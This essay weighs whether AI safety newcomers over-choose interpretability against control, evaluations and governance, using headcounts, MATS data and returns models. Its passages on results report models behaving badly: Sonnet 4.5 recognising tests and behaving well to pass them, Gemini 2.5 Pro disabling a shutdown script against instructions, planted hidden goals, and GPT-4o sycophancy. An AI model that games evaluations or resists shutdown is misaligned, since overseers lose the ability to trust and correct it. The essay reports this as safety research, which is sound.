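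Some of the reasons newcomers are drawn to interpretability are stronger evidence of bias than others. Good publicity, high salaries and a shortage of tutorials in other areas have little bearing on whether one more researcher would be useful. Short feedback loops and cheap experiments are real advantages for research, and they justify somewhat more people working in an area that has them. Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons contributes to interpretability's appeal.

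The would-be mentors in the 2024 MATS figures were also most interested in interpretability, which makes it harder to dismiss this preference as a beginners' mistake. They were experienced enough to offer to supervise others, so good tutorials and free computing are unlikely to have attracted them. But they may have entered the field by the same route a few years earlier and stayed. There were also only 54 of them, and people may be more inclined to volunteer in an area that already has many mentors.

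If teaching materials caused much of interpretability's pull on newcomers, that pull should weaken as other areas get their own materials. This seems to be roughly what happened between 2024 and 2026, when ARENA expanded its teaching and applications at MATS became more evenly spread across research areas. But during the same period, leading interpretability researchers such as Nanda also lowered their expectations of full reverse-engineering, and models started to misbehave in ways that evaluators and control researchers could study directly.

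### Looking under the streetlight

Critics worry that interpretability researchers study whatever their tools make easy to study, even if what they need to learn lies elsewhere. Segerie says researchers first studied induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time, because they were easy to study. John Wentworth makes a similar complaint about AI safety as a whole, that newcomers move towards easy things. Nanda accepts a mild version of this criticism. Most projects in a young field fail, he says, so people favour the ones where they think they can make progress.

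AI safety researchers can defend working on easy problems because they don't know where the answers are, and practice on easy problems can give them methods for harder ones. But this defence gets weaker with each additional person who works on the same easy problems.

One defence of newcomers who choose interpretability is that they can do little else productively. Without a mentor, money or access to a company's models, a beginner can replicate an interpretability paper but can't run a large training experiment. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. After a week on each subject, participants in ARENA's summer 2026 course rated their own competence at 7.3 out of 10 for evaluations and 6.4 for interpretability. In January the scores were 7.9 and 7.0. These ratings don't measure the ability to do useful research, but they give no reason to think that beginners find interpretability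 easier to learn than evaluations.

Governance may also be open to beginners. Segerie quotes Ngo's careers advice that someone with no background could plausibly, within six months, write a paper that advances technical governance. SPAR's 30 or more policy projects in autumn 2025 let people try such work under supervision. Segerie also points to attacks on models and their safety filters as simple projects that have contributed something useful.

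A better defence is that interpretability brings people into AI safety who would otherwise have stayed out. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this is true of many people, possibly including himself. Segerie called interpretability a honeypot that is very good at recruiting technical people, but thought most of them should then do something else.

Whether interpretability's appeal helps AI safety as a whole depends partly on what fraction of its recruits would otherwise have done no safety work. Call that fraction r, and assume the rest would have gone into another area of safety. Suppose one more researcher does an amount of good v in interpretability and w elsewhere. Each recruit adds v to interpretability and takes an average of (1 − r)w from the other areas, so the field gains if v is greater than (1 − r)w. If r is 30%, the field gains as long as a researcher in interpretability does more than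 70% as much good as one elsewhere. If r is zero, the researcher has to do more good in interpretability than elsewhere.

No one has a good estimate of r. The calculation also assumes there is room for everyone, but a recruit from outside safety may displace someone already committed to the field.

The recruitment defence does not show that recruits should stay in interpretability. The field would do better if they came for interpretability and then moved to wherever they could do the most good, as Segerie hoped. But the defence depends on people who took up safety work only because they love working out what neural networks have learned, and they may go back to physics or take a job in industry if the alternative is writing evaluations.

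Newcomers who move from interpretability to another area can take some of their training with them. Nanda thinks that people who are struggling to get into any area might benefit from learning some interpretability, because they will gain technical skills. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asked applicants to his stream to spend about 12 hours trying to make progress on an interpretability problem and then write up what they had learned. Running experiments, doubting the results and explaining them clearly are useful in most technical safety work. Nanda says people in control have told him that they also value good empirical scientists, and Cody Rushing, one of his former MATS fellows, now works on control at Redwood Research.

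Interpretability isn't necessarily the best place to train. ARENA's students learn to build a small language model from scratch, which is useful preparation for several areas. Someone who expects to work on evaluations could spend the rest of their training on those. Starting with interpretability does little harm if people explore other areas afterwards, but Nanda warns that it is very easy to learn about nothing else, decide that interpretability is amazing and never consider another area.

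## Has interpretability achieved enough to justify its share?

Interpretability researchers have produced several results that help with AI safety, mostly with simple tools such as probes. These results show that the field is useful, but they are weaker evidence that it deserves its share of talent. One of the best results came from a team of five, and nobody has carefully compared the field's results with what interpretability researchers could have done in evaluations, control or governance.

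### The case from opportunity cost

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie called interpretability "not such a bad egg" but thought that its researchers, especially those at big AI companies, could reduce risk more by doing something else.

Segerie's main reason was that people can probably achieve any practical goal of interpretability better without it. He took deception as the test case, because catching models that mislead their overseers was the usual motive for the research. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie thought researchers had reached level two. He expected that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would have done so through ordinary prompting.

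He also doubted that better tools would change this. One hope was to list every concept, or feature, that a model represents and check the list for dangerous ones. Segerie objected that a feature isn't dangerous in itself. A component that responds to pictures of guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun. Broad abilities such as hacking make a model dangerous, and they can arise from many harmless parts.

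He preferred alternatives such as benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, public demonstrations of what AI can do wrong, attacks on models' safeguards, and technical work for regulators. He gave the most weight to coordination between developers and governments. He argued that enough coordination would prevent a catastrophe but even perfect interpretability would not, because many of the ways AI could cause one don't involve a deceptive model.

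Segerie's argument is weak on these alternatives, which he said he would not argue much for. An argument from opportunity cost needs an estimate of both options. He went through 20 proposed benefits of interpretability and disputed most of them, but did little more than list the alternatives. He also thought there should probably be a "non-zero amount" of interpretability researchers, which is consistent with keeping the field at its current size or making it much smaller.

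### Understanding as a reason in itself

Richard Ngo, whose reply to the essay compared interpretability with Galileo's astronomy, thought the prospect of a principled understanding of deep learning was reason enough to pursue the research. Segerie had written that AI should be safe by design, so that nobody has to inspect it for hidden dangers. Ngo answered that designing a safe neural network requires understanding what goes on inside it.

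This is compatible with his concession that junior researchers were probably overweighting interpretability. The hope of unforeseen benefits is a reason to have the field, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the field should have a hundred researchers or a thousand.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended interpretability on more practical grounds, as a bet on creating new tools that other safety methods could use. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. If each could see what the other was internally "thinking about", it could criticise the other's hidden reasoning as well as its stated arguments. After an alarming incident, similar tools might show whether a model had been deceptive or had just lacked a relevant fact. Shah didn't try to predict which tools would matter, but he liked testing interpretability on practical tasks, because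 researchers who have misunderstood a model will fail at them.

Shah also thought that Segerie's objections were too broad. Segerie had warned that interpretability could speed up AI development, and that training a model against an interpretability tool may teach the model to fool the tool. Both problems affect almost any method of building aligned models, so Shah suggested that Segerie was really objecting to alignment research in general. Segerie largely agreed. He thought most alignment work was less important than governance work, and had picked interpretability as a narrower subject to practise on. His argument is therefore a better reason to move people from technical research into governance than to move them from interpretability to, say, scalable oversight.

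He added that if Google DeepMind's safety team had a fixed number of places, it should use them for papers that help governments and companies coordinate, because the company's prestige would give such papers influence. Interpretability needs little prestige or computing power, so people elsewhere could do it. This argument is about who should do the research, and it would hold even if the total number of interpretability researchers were right.

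Others took positions in between. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, thought current work was very far from being useful but that nobody could be very confident a new field would fail. The dialogue also includes the objection that Segerie's essay extended pessimism about reverse-engineering to more modest uses of a model's internals. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a direct reply to the essay, sketches a way the research could succeed. Deception is a high-level behaviour, and perhaps only a few such behaviours are active as a model produces each word, so checking for it might take little effort even if nobody understands every neuron. The reply's writer gives this particular scenario at most a 50% chance, concludes only that the world needs some fundamental interpretability research, and explicitly declines to rank it above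 coordination, politics or black-box testing.

### What Segerie later changed his mind about

Around the start of 2025, Segerie reviewed his essay and gave a rough probability that each claim had been right. Below are the main claims he changed his mind about or became unsure of, followed by two he still held.

| Claim in 2023 | Probability that it was right | His comment in the review |
|---|---|---|
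| Useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | Useful tools probably wouldn't advance AI capabilities much |
| Interpretability could be harmful | 10–30% | He was probably wrong |
| Listing a model's features is a hopeless route to safety | 30–70% | Sparse autoencoders worked surprisingly well, but they miss much of what a model knows |
| Auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach | 30–70% | Too strong, but auditing without it is much simpler |
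| Steering a model through its activations is just another form of prompting or fine-tuning | 30–70% | Overconfident, since it might give better control |
| It is usually better to do without interpretability | 30–70% | Still basically right, but perhaps not in future |
| Reverse-engineering has no clear way forward | Over 90% | Not much progress |
| People trying to reduce AI risk should spread their efforts more widely | Over 90% | He was glad that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had broadened their teaching |

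Segerie also admitted that he had been too dismissive of the general value of understanding models, which brings him closer to Ngo. But he said he could not name one interpretability technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. His review mentions a possible exception from the company Sieve, which reported that sparse autoencoders let it control a model more precisely than other methods could. In Sieve's setting, prompts often ran past 10,000 tokens and models ignored written instructions. Segerie thought this might still be a toy example.

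Segerie's priorities barely changed. He judged that most of the alternatives he had recommended had advanced safety more than interpretability had, and that AI companies' responsible scaling policies (published commitments on testing and safeguards) had done much more for safety than the companies' interpretability research. These are personal judgments unsupported by measurement, and by then he had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue the approach he favoured. But he made them in a review that was frank about his mistakes.

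### High investment, no returns

Hendrycks and Hiscott were harsher in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that the returns from over a decade of research were "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources. They doubted that success was possible, because a leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. Anything that short will leave out the rare cases in which models are most likely to be dangerous.

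They supported this with five examples, two of them from image models. Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, looks for what activates a particular neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. This is a serious failure of saliency maps, but it is weak evidence about current interpretability research, which mostly studies language models with other tools.

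Two more examples concern language models. In 2021 researchers studying BERT found a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning, until they tried another dataset and it responded to different kinds of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but the components' performance declined when the team slightly changed the task's format. Both results count more against ambitious interpretability, which needs nearly complete explanations, than against a monitor that only has to flag bad behaviour reliably.

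The most recent failure Hendrycks and Hiscott cite is Google DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The baseline that beat them was a probe, which is itself an interpretability tool, so the same finding is also one of the main successes of pragmatic interpretability.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and alters them to make a model more honest, for instance, or harder to attack. Arb Research's broad count of the field would include much of this work, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are partly arguing for moving people from one kind of interpretability to another. One reader of their article described a study that doesn't clearly support either side. In a small language model, 13 of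 15 features had almost no effect when removed individually, but three groups of features that tended to activate together had two to seven times the effect of the most influential single feature.

Their article also gives no figure for the returns of any other area. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* puts funding for interpretability at tens of millions of dollars. Whether that was a high cost depends on what the same money would have bought in other areas.

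In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford academic Christopher Potts answered the charge that interpretability has produced no returns by listing improvements to AI models. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a type of language model. But this doesn't help the case for interpretability as safety research. Segerie had cited the same discovery in 2023 as evidence that interpretability was speeding up AI development.

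Potts conceded in August 2025 that he had no success story for interpretability in safety. He cited GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions, without using interpretability.

### Results on safety tasks

The hidden-goal experiment at Anthropic, by Sam Marks and colleagues, is often cited as a success. Most of the competing teams found the goal, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the winning team's only member in New York finished before colleagues on the US west coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team and did less well, so the tool was probably not the only thing that mattered. There were too few teams to tell how much of the win came from the tool and how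 much from skill or luck.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind pointed out another limitation. The competitors' dataset included some of the obviously suspicious documents used to implant the goal, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. It is unclear whether those solutions would work on a model that had picked up a bad goal by accident.

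Probes have done well at catching misuse. In Google DeepMind's tests they reportedly detected harmful requests 99.9% of the time, but Nanda warned 80,000 Hours that this would impress people more than it should. The tests did not cover whether the model itself had harmful intentions. Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic later found that probes also work on leading models for serious risks such as help with biological weapons.

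The best example so far is probably Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On the company's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to being tested. When the team subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

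Nanda's team at Google DeepMind pointed out that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it. The team didn't think this had happened, and it could not think of another method likely to work better. More realistic tests are the obvious alternative, but they are difficult to write because Sonnet 4.5 can recognise text written by a language model. The audit therefore seems to meet the challenge Segerie set earlier that year, which was to name an interpretability technique that beats other methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

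Interpretability methods can also help during training. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it misbehave much more widely. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, in a MATS project supervised by Nanda's team, found a way to prevent this without changing the data. They identified the parts of the model's activations that represented unwanted concepts and removed them during training. Developers could use this method when they know their data would cause unwanted behavior but cannot clean it.

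### When simpler methods were enough

Simpler methods sometimes do just as well. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving maths problems, the model learned that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. In some runs it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They never had to look at its activations. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after a similar change, so the explanation may not cover every model.

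Sparse autoencoders have the most disappointing record relative to the effort spent on them. Nanda's team, which worked on them for much of 2024, had predicted that classifiers built on them would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge, and in the audit of Sonnet 4.5 they did no better than the direction from a single pair of prompts. Their main strength is finding things researchers didn't know to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it recognises a person or place. Google DeepMind cut back its work on them because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

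Other researchers have had trouble settling how useful sparse autoencoders are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites the AxBench benchmark, whose creators reported that even simple baselines did better at steering, but the paper's title indicates that such benchmarks are in doubt too. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in their aims and set-ups make it hard to draw conclusions about effectiveness. A study that compared sparse autoencoders with simple methods on an important task would be more valuable than another of the same kind, which is unlikely to add much.

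### How much ambitious work to keep

Nanda's position is narrower than Segerie's or Hendrycks's. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal". He did not want people to conclude that the field should shrink a lot. Interpretability can have the same expected value under his old and new views. For example, a 5% chance of 100 units of good and a 50% chance of 10 units are both worth 5 units on average. But the kind of work that makes sense changes, because the new view doesn't depend on anyone fully understanding a model.

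His team therefore wants the next interpretability researcher to work on practical safety problems, while some people continue with reverse-engineering as one bet among several. The team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded. Its impression is that most people in the field do curiosity-driven basic science, including but not limited to full reverse-engineering. It expects this sort of research to attract more people than it deserves because researchers enjoy it, but that expectation isn't based on what the research has produced.

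Ambitious interpretability still has defenders. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which an OpenAI interpretability researcher wrote in a personal capacity in December 2025, compares it to using a proper debugger, which quickly exposes wrong assumptions. Without one, a programmer adds print statements and guesses from limited output. The researcher also argues that safety methods are more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why they work now.

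The same essay describes measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in total. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the earlier team studied an existing one. The essay also acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

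Progress on small models continued in 2026. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple stories so that each neuron had to specialise. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one of its predictions. The researchers also used the model's neurons as a known answer to test how well interpretability tools recover them. A transcoder, which imitates how part of a network turns inputs into outputs, came considerably closer than a sparse autoencoder. Such tests help a field that has struggled to check its own results, but a five-layer model is far smaller than the models people worry about.

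One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because ruling out hidden structure would require knowing every detail of the model. Experiments are also hard to interpret because when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate. The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue because it seemed especially likely to produce new tools.

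Another commenter thought pragmatic methods would eventually stop helping, because a model has an incentive to hide any warning sign that developers act on. Real understanding might let developers fix the cause instead. The commenter thought a line of research should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

Ngo and Shah returned to the subject in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Ngo said interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He was unsure whether evaluations and most governance work did more good than harm. Shah answered that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that this kind of safety work substantially reduces risk overall. Interpretability's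 modest practical record is little reason to send people elsewhere if one shares Ngo's doubts about the alternatives, but for someone who agrees with Shah, the choice depends on which area has the most useful work left to do.

### From past results to numbers of researchers

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 interviews with experienced people, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, before most of the results came in. The interviews included a question about which research direction would reduce existential risk the most. Six people named interpretability and two spoke against it, while black-box evaluations and governance got four votes each. Hubinger thought interpretability was the only way to rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra, another respondent, thought evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed and interpretability might provide 100% after breakthroughs, but she doubted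 there was time. She and Ryan Greenblatt wanted more work on evaluations relative to interpretability. Someone could also have named interpretability as the best direction while thinking it had enough people.

A field's good record doesn't show that it needs more people, because the record reflects the work of its average researcher, or often its best few. Lindsey's team, for example, had five members. Google DeepMind attributed its success partly to excellent judgment and partly to early access to new models and private training data, which most newcomers won't have.

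Suppose 100 interpretability researchers produce ten useful safety results in a year, eight of them from 20 people with this kind of access. The average is 0.1 results per person, but only 0.025 for the other 80. If evaluators without special access average 0.05, a newcomer without it would produce twice as many useful results in evaluations, even though interpretability's overall average is higher. These figures are invented, and work such as Casademunt and Juang's shows that fellows can produce useful results too. But a field's total successes can be a poor guide to what the next person would achieve.

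The areas also depend on each other. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 stopped working because the model recognised them, and interpretability researchers partly repaired them. If more models recognise their tests, interpretability will become more valuable as models improve, whatever its record so far. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, but he would also invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

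Past results are least informative about ambitious work, because its supporters never promised practical benefits within a few years. Its slow progress since 2023 is a good reason to lower expectations, but doesn't rule out success in ten years. Nanda's team gives particular weight to the possibility that human-level AI will arrive within two to five years, in which case a ten-year project would finish too late. Someone who expects human-level AI to take 20 years could reasonably want more people doing ambitious research, even given the same record.

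## Would one more researcher do more good in another area?

In McAleese's 2025 headcount, control had about a tenth as many researchers as interpretability, so one more person may well do more good in control. How much more depends on how quickly extra researchers become less useful as an area grows, which nobody has measured for AI safety. A newcomer also needs a mentor or a job, and competition for these seems to vary much less between areas than the headcounts do.

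### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The usual way of comparing areas comes from charitable giving. In its early work on choosing causes, GiveWell judged them by importance, tractability and crowdedness, and expected the most promising to stand out on at least one.

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* explains how the organization now compares problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, and a problem is tractable if more funding could lead to significant progress. Tuberculosis is neglected compared with cancer, which causes roughly eight times as many deaths but gets about 100 times as much research funding, or more than 12 times as much per death. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has put more weight on importance and less on tractability, which is hard to predict a few years ahead.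 It has found that the first dollars into a neglected field can go especially far, but that crowded fields still offer good opportunities if the fields are important enough.

80,000 Hours turned the three criteria into quantities that multiply together. For a research area, they are:

- the good done by solving each 1% of the problem (scale)
- the percentage of the problem solved by each 1% increase in staff (solvability)
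- the percentage increase in staff from one more researcher (neglectedness)

80,000 Hours estimates how much good one more researcher would do by multiplying a problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness. It defines solvability as the share of the problem that would be solved if the resources spent on it doubled. Neglectedness depends only on how many people already work on the problem. One more person increases a staff of 11 by 9% and a staff of 122 by 0.8%.

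80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference. An area with ten full-time staff gets 10 points for neglectedness, and one with a hundred gets 8. The elevenfold difference in staff between control and interpretability would therefore put them about two points apart. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less in the total score as a close call, so by its standard the difference in staff would not be enough to decide between the two areas, even if they were equal in every other way.

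The scores also depend on how broadly people define an area. 80,000 Hours warns that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, because it is a particularly promising part of it. Similarly, if someone split interpretability into probes, reverse-engineering and the diagnosis of odd behaviour, each would look more neglected, even with the same people doing the same work. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects more generally that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

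A donor's framework may also be a poor guide to choosing a career. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014), GiveWell's co-founder said that climate change ranked low on his list for donors, but that crowded fields like it "always have room for another good person". Unlike more money, a talented person may bring a new insight to a crowded field. Karnofsky added that neglected causes often lack money, which makes it harder to get a job in them.

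### A worked comparison with AI control

The earlier toy model, in which each doubling of staff adds the same amount of good, also works with the real headcounts. An area with n researchers does w × ln(n) good, where w is higher for more valuable areas, so the next person adds about w/n.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 122 people in interpretability and 11 in organisations labelled AI control. If the good a newcomer does falls in proportion to the number of people already in an area, interpretability would have to be about 11 times as valuable as control at the same size for a newcomer to do as much good there.

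The figure of 11 people leaves out the big AI companies. If 60 people work on control, the factor drops from 11 to 2. A looser definition of control could raise the number of people further. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS called control the safety community's main strategy, measured by people and money. But he meant the broad plan of getting AI systems to do much of the alignment research, and most people working towards that would not call themselves control researchers.

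The result is even more sensitive to the shape of the curve. Suppose an area's value is w × n^0.8, so that doubling the staff increases the value by 74%. The next person adds 0.8w/n^0.2, which falls much more slowly as the area grows. Interpretability would then need to be only 1.6 times as valuable as control if control has 11 people, and 1.15 times as valuable if it has 60.

These numbers are illustrative, and the answer depends on how fast returns diminish. In the first version of the model, someone who thinks interpretability is twice as valuable as control should choose control if control has 11 people, and should be almost indifferent if it has 60. If the exponent is 0.8, they should choose interpretability in either case.

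For evaluations, which has 100 people in the same table, the factor is at most 1.2.

### How fast returns diminish

The argument for a logarithm comes from Cotton-Barratt's essay *Areas of endeavour*, written for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with how useful their solutions are. Say there are ten problems that take a month each, ten that take ten months and ten that take a hundred. If researchers start with the easiest, the first batch takes 10 months of work, the second 100 and the third 1,000. Each batch does about the same amount of good, so each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same benefit.

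Cotton-Barratt found a similar pattern whether researchers know which problems offer the best return or don't and work on all of them at once. Returns fell more slowly in the second case. In one example with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced the value of further work by a factor of 1.4, instead of the factor of 2 expected under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He doubted that this difference matters much, because real fields usually find new questions as they grow.

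He warned that the rule can break down near the beginning or end of a field, so it may not hold for control, which is near its beginning. The rule also assumes that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest, but some supporters of ambitious interpretability hope for such a discovery.

Economists have tried to measure diminishing returns to research directly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review the methods for fitting a standard equation:

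growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research going on, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Like the 0.8 in the model above, the exponent λ describes crowding at any one time, such as when researchers duplicate each other's work.

Estimates of λ vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, which means that doubling research effort increases output by only 15%. It also found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research effort by labour, so 0.2 may be too low for a model based on headcounts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.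 At that value, doubling research effort increases output by 68%.

The table shows how many times as valuable as control interpretability has to be for the next person to do equal good in both.

| How value grows with staff | Control has 11 people | Control has 60 people |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 11 | 2.0 |
| Exponent of 0.2 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Exponent of 0.75 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Exponent of 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.15 |
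| No diminishing returns | 1 | 1 |

None of these exponents comes from a field like AI safety. Economists mostly estimate them for whole economies or large industries, and Erdil and colleagues explain why even those estimates are unreliable. It is often unclear whose work to count. For chess programs, one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. The narrow count can grow much faster in a new field because it starts from a lower base. Often, no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Anyone estimating λ for interpretability would have the same trouble deciding whether to count academics and commercial start-ups.

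The worked model also leaves out β. Interpretability is older than control, so its researchers have probably solved more of their easy problems, which is another reason to choose control. But they also have more previous work to build on.

### When researchers make each other more useful

Returns can increase as a field grows if people share what they build. Once one group has trained a sparse autoencoder on a model and released it, hundreds of others can use it with little extra work. If sharing raised the exponent to 1.2, the next person would do as much good in interpretability as in control even if interpretability were only 0.6 times as valuable.

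80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish as a problem area grows. It thinks they might increase at very small scales, though this is more likely within an organisation than across a whole area. For example, a few more researchers might give a small area a second team to check the first team's results, or enough senior people to take on students. This possibility strengthens the case for joining control more than the case for joining interpretability, which already has far more than a dozen people.

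However, joining a small research area early may do little good if others don't follow. One forum commenter gave the example of the COVID vaccine. When the pandemic began, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but going from $1 million to $2 million would have been nearly useless, because distributing it to billions of people costs far more. Early work like this helps mainly if it leads to more spending later.

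The model also treats the areas as separate, although they overlap. Nanda described to 80,000 Hours how a control scheme might use a probe to screen everything an AI does and pass only the most suspicious 1% to an expensive monitor. This would cut the cost of monitoring about 100-fold. Someone who makes that probe more reliable is doing interpretability, but much of the benefit goes to control. The more of interpretability's value comes from work like this, the less AI safety gains when someone moves between the two areas.

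### Oversubscribed and still short of people

In a 2025 interview, Nanda said he expected interpretability to be oversubscribed. He also said that a much larger fraction of AI researchers should work on safety, in every area including his own.

These two views are compatible. In the worked model, w/n is positive for every area, so someone who leaves ordinary AI work for safety does some good in any area. Interpretability is oversubscribed if a person who has already chosen safety would do more good in another area of safety. Nanda advised people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected area.

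Besides his worry about control, he was concerned that few people seemed excited about making AI safe in the first place, and said that scalable oversight and robustness to attack got too little discussion. He also wanted more work on methods for detecting subtle misalignment that are robust enough for developers to train against. He noted that which areas are most neglected can change quickly, and newcomers' choices had already become more evenly spread by 2026.

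### Why one more applicant is not one more researcher

Nanda pointed out that a lack of interest is often not what limits an area's growth. Teams can only expand so fast, and senior researchers have limited time to mentor and hire.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS's latest programme had accepted 4 or 5% of the people who filled in the first form, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. At these acceptance rates, if one applicant dropped out, someone else would nearly always take their place.

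The effect on the field therefore depends on who is next in line. Suppose an interpretability stream and a control stream each have one place left. A strong applicant would do 10 units of good in interpretability or 8 in control. The next applicant in line for interpretability would do 9, and the next for control would do 6. If the strong applicant takes the interpretability place, the total is 16. If they take the control place, the total is 17, although they personally do less. But if the next interpretability applicant would do only 7, that total falls to 15, and the strong applicant should choose interpretability. A popular stream is more likely to have someone nearly as good next in line.

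Interpretability has 11 times as many researchers as control, but competition for places differs much less between interpretability and other areas. At MATS in summer 2026, the established interpretability mentors averaged 1.4 times as many applications as the other streams. If every stream had the same number of places, an applicant would be about 30% less likely to get into an interpretability stream than into another one. Applicants can largely make up for this disadvantage by applying to both kinds of stream, as many do.

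What rejected applicants do next matters more than how many there are. If an interpretability mentor turns someone down and they then join an evaluations team, the field loses a few weeks of their work. But it may lose a whole career if someone who would have been good at control spends a year preparing for interpretability and then gives up. Nanda's main complaint was that people apply to too few things and are bad at judging which areas suit them. He would be sad if someone who could do solid work in interpretability applied only to work on control because it is neglected, and didn't get in.

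There is little evidence on how many people the field loses in this way. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Their backgrounds included technology, policy, law and operations. This suggests that the barriers affect experienced professionals too, but interviews like these provide little evidence about people who gave up early.

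Competition is probably getting worse. Kidd estimated that applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, while the field was growing by about 25%. If applications grow by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, there will be 1.7 times as many applications per job after three years. Prospects are much better for people who get into the programme. Kidd said that 80% of its 446 past fellows had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, including some independent researchers who live on grants.

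### Whom employers want

Many safety organisations say they struggle to hire, even though many people want to join them. According to Kidd, they have money and a clear need for staff but can't find enough people who meet their standards. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and one of its managers had 18 people reporting to them. An employer in that position has to ask whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether they could soon manage others.

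MATS has studied these needs in two rounds of interviews. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* describes the first, in which MATS interviewed 31 researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others in the winter and spring of 2024. MATS used the interviews to sort researchers into three types. Connectors turn theoretical arguments into new lines of experimental research, iterators develop existing lines through experiments, and amplifiers manage people and projects.

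MATS found that organisations with fewer than ten staff and safety teams at the big AI companies most wanted iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. Few employers wanted to hire connectors, partly because the good ones tend to lead their own organisations. These findings apply across research areas, so they can't show whether interpretability or control needs more people, but they suggest that the kind of work a newcomer can do matters as well as the subject.

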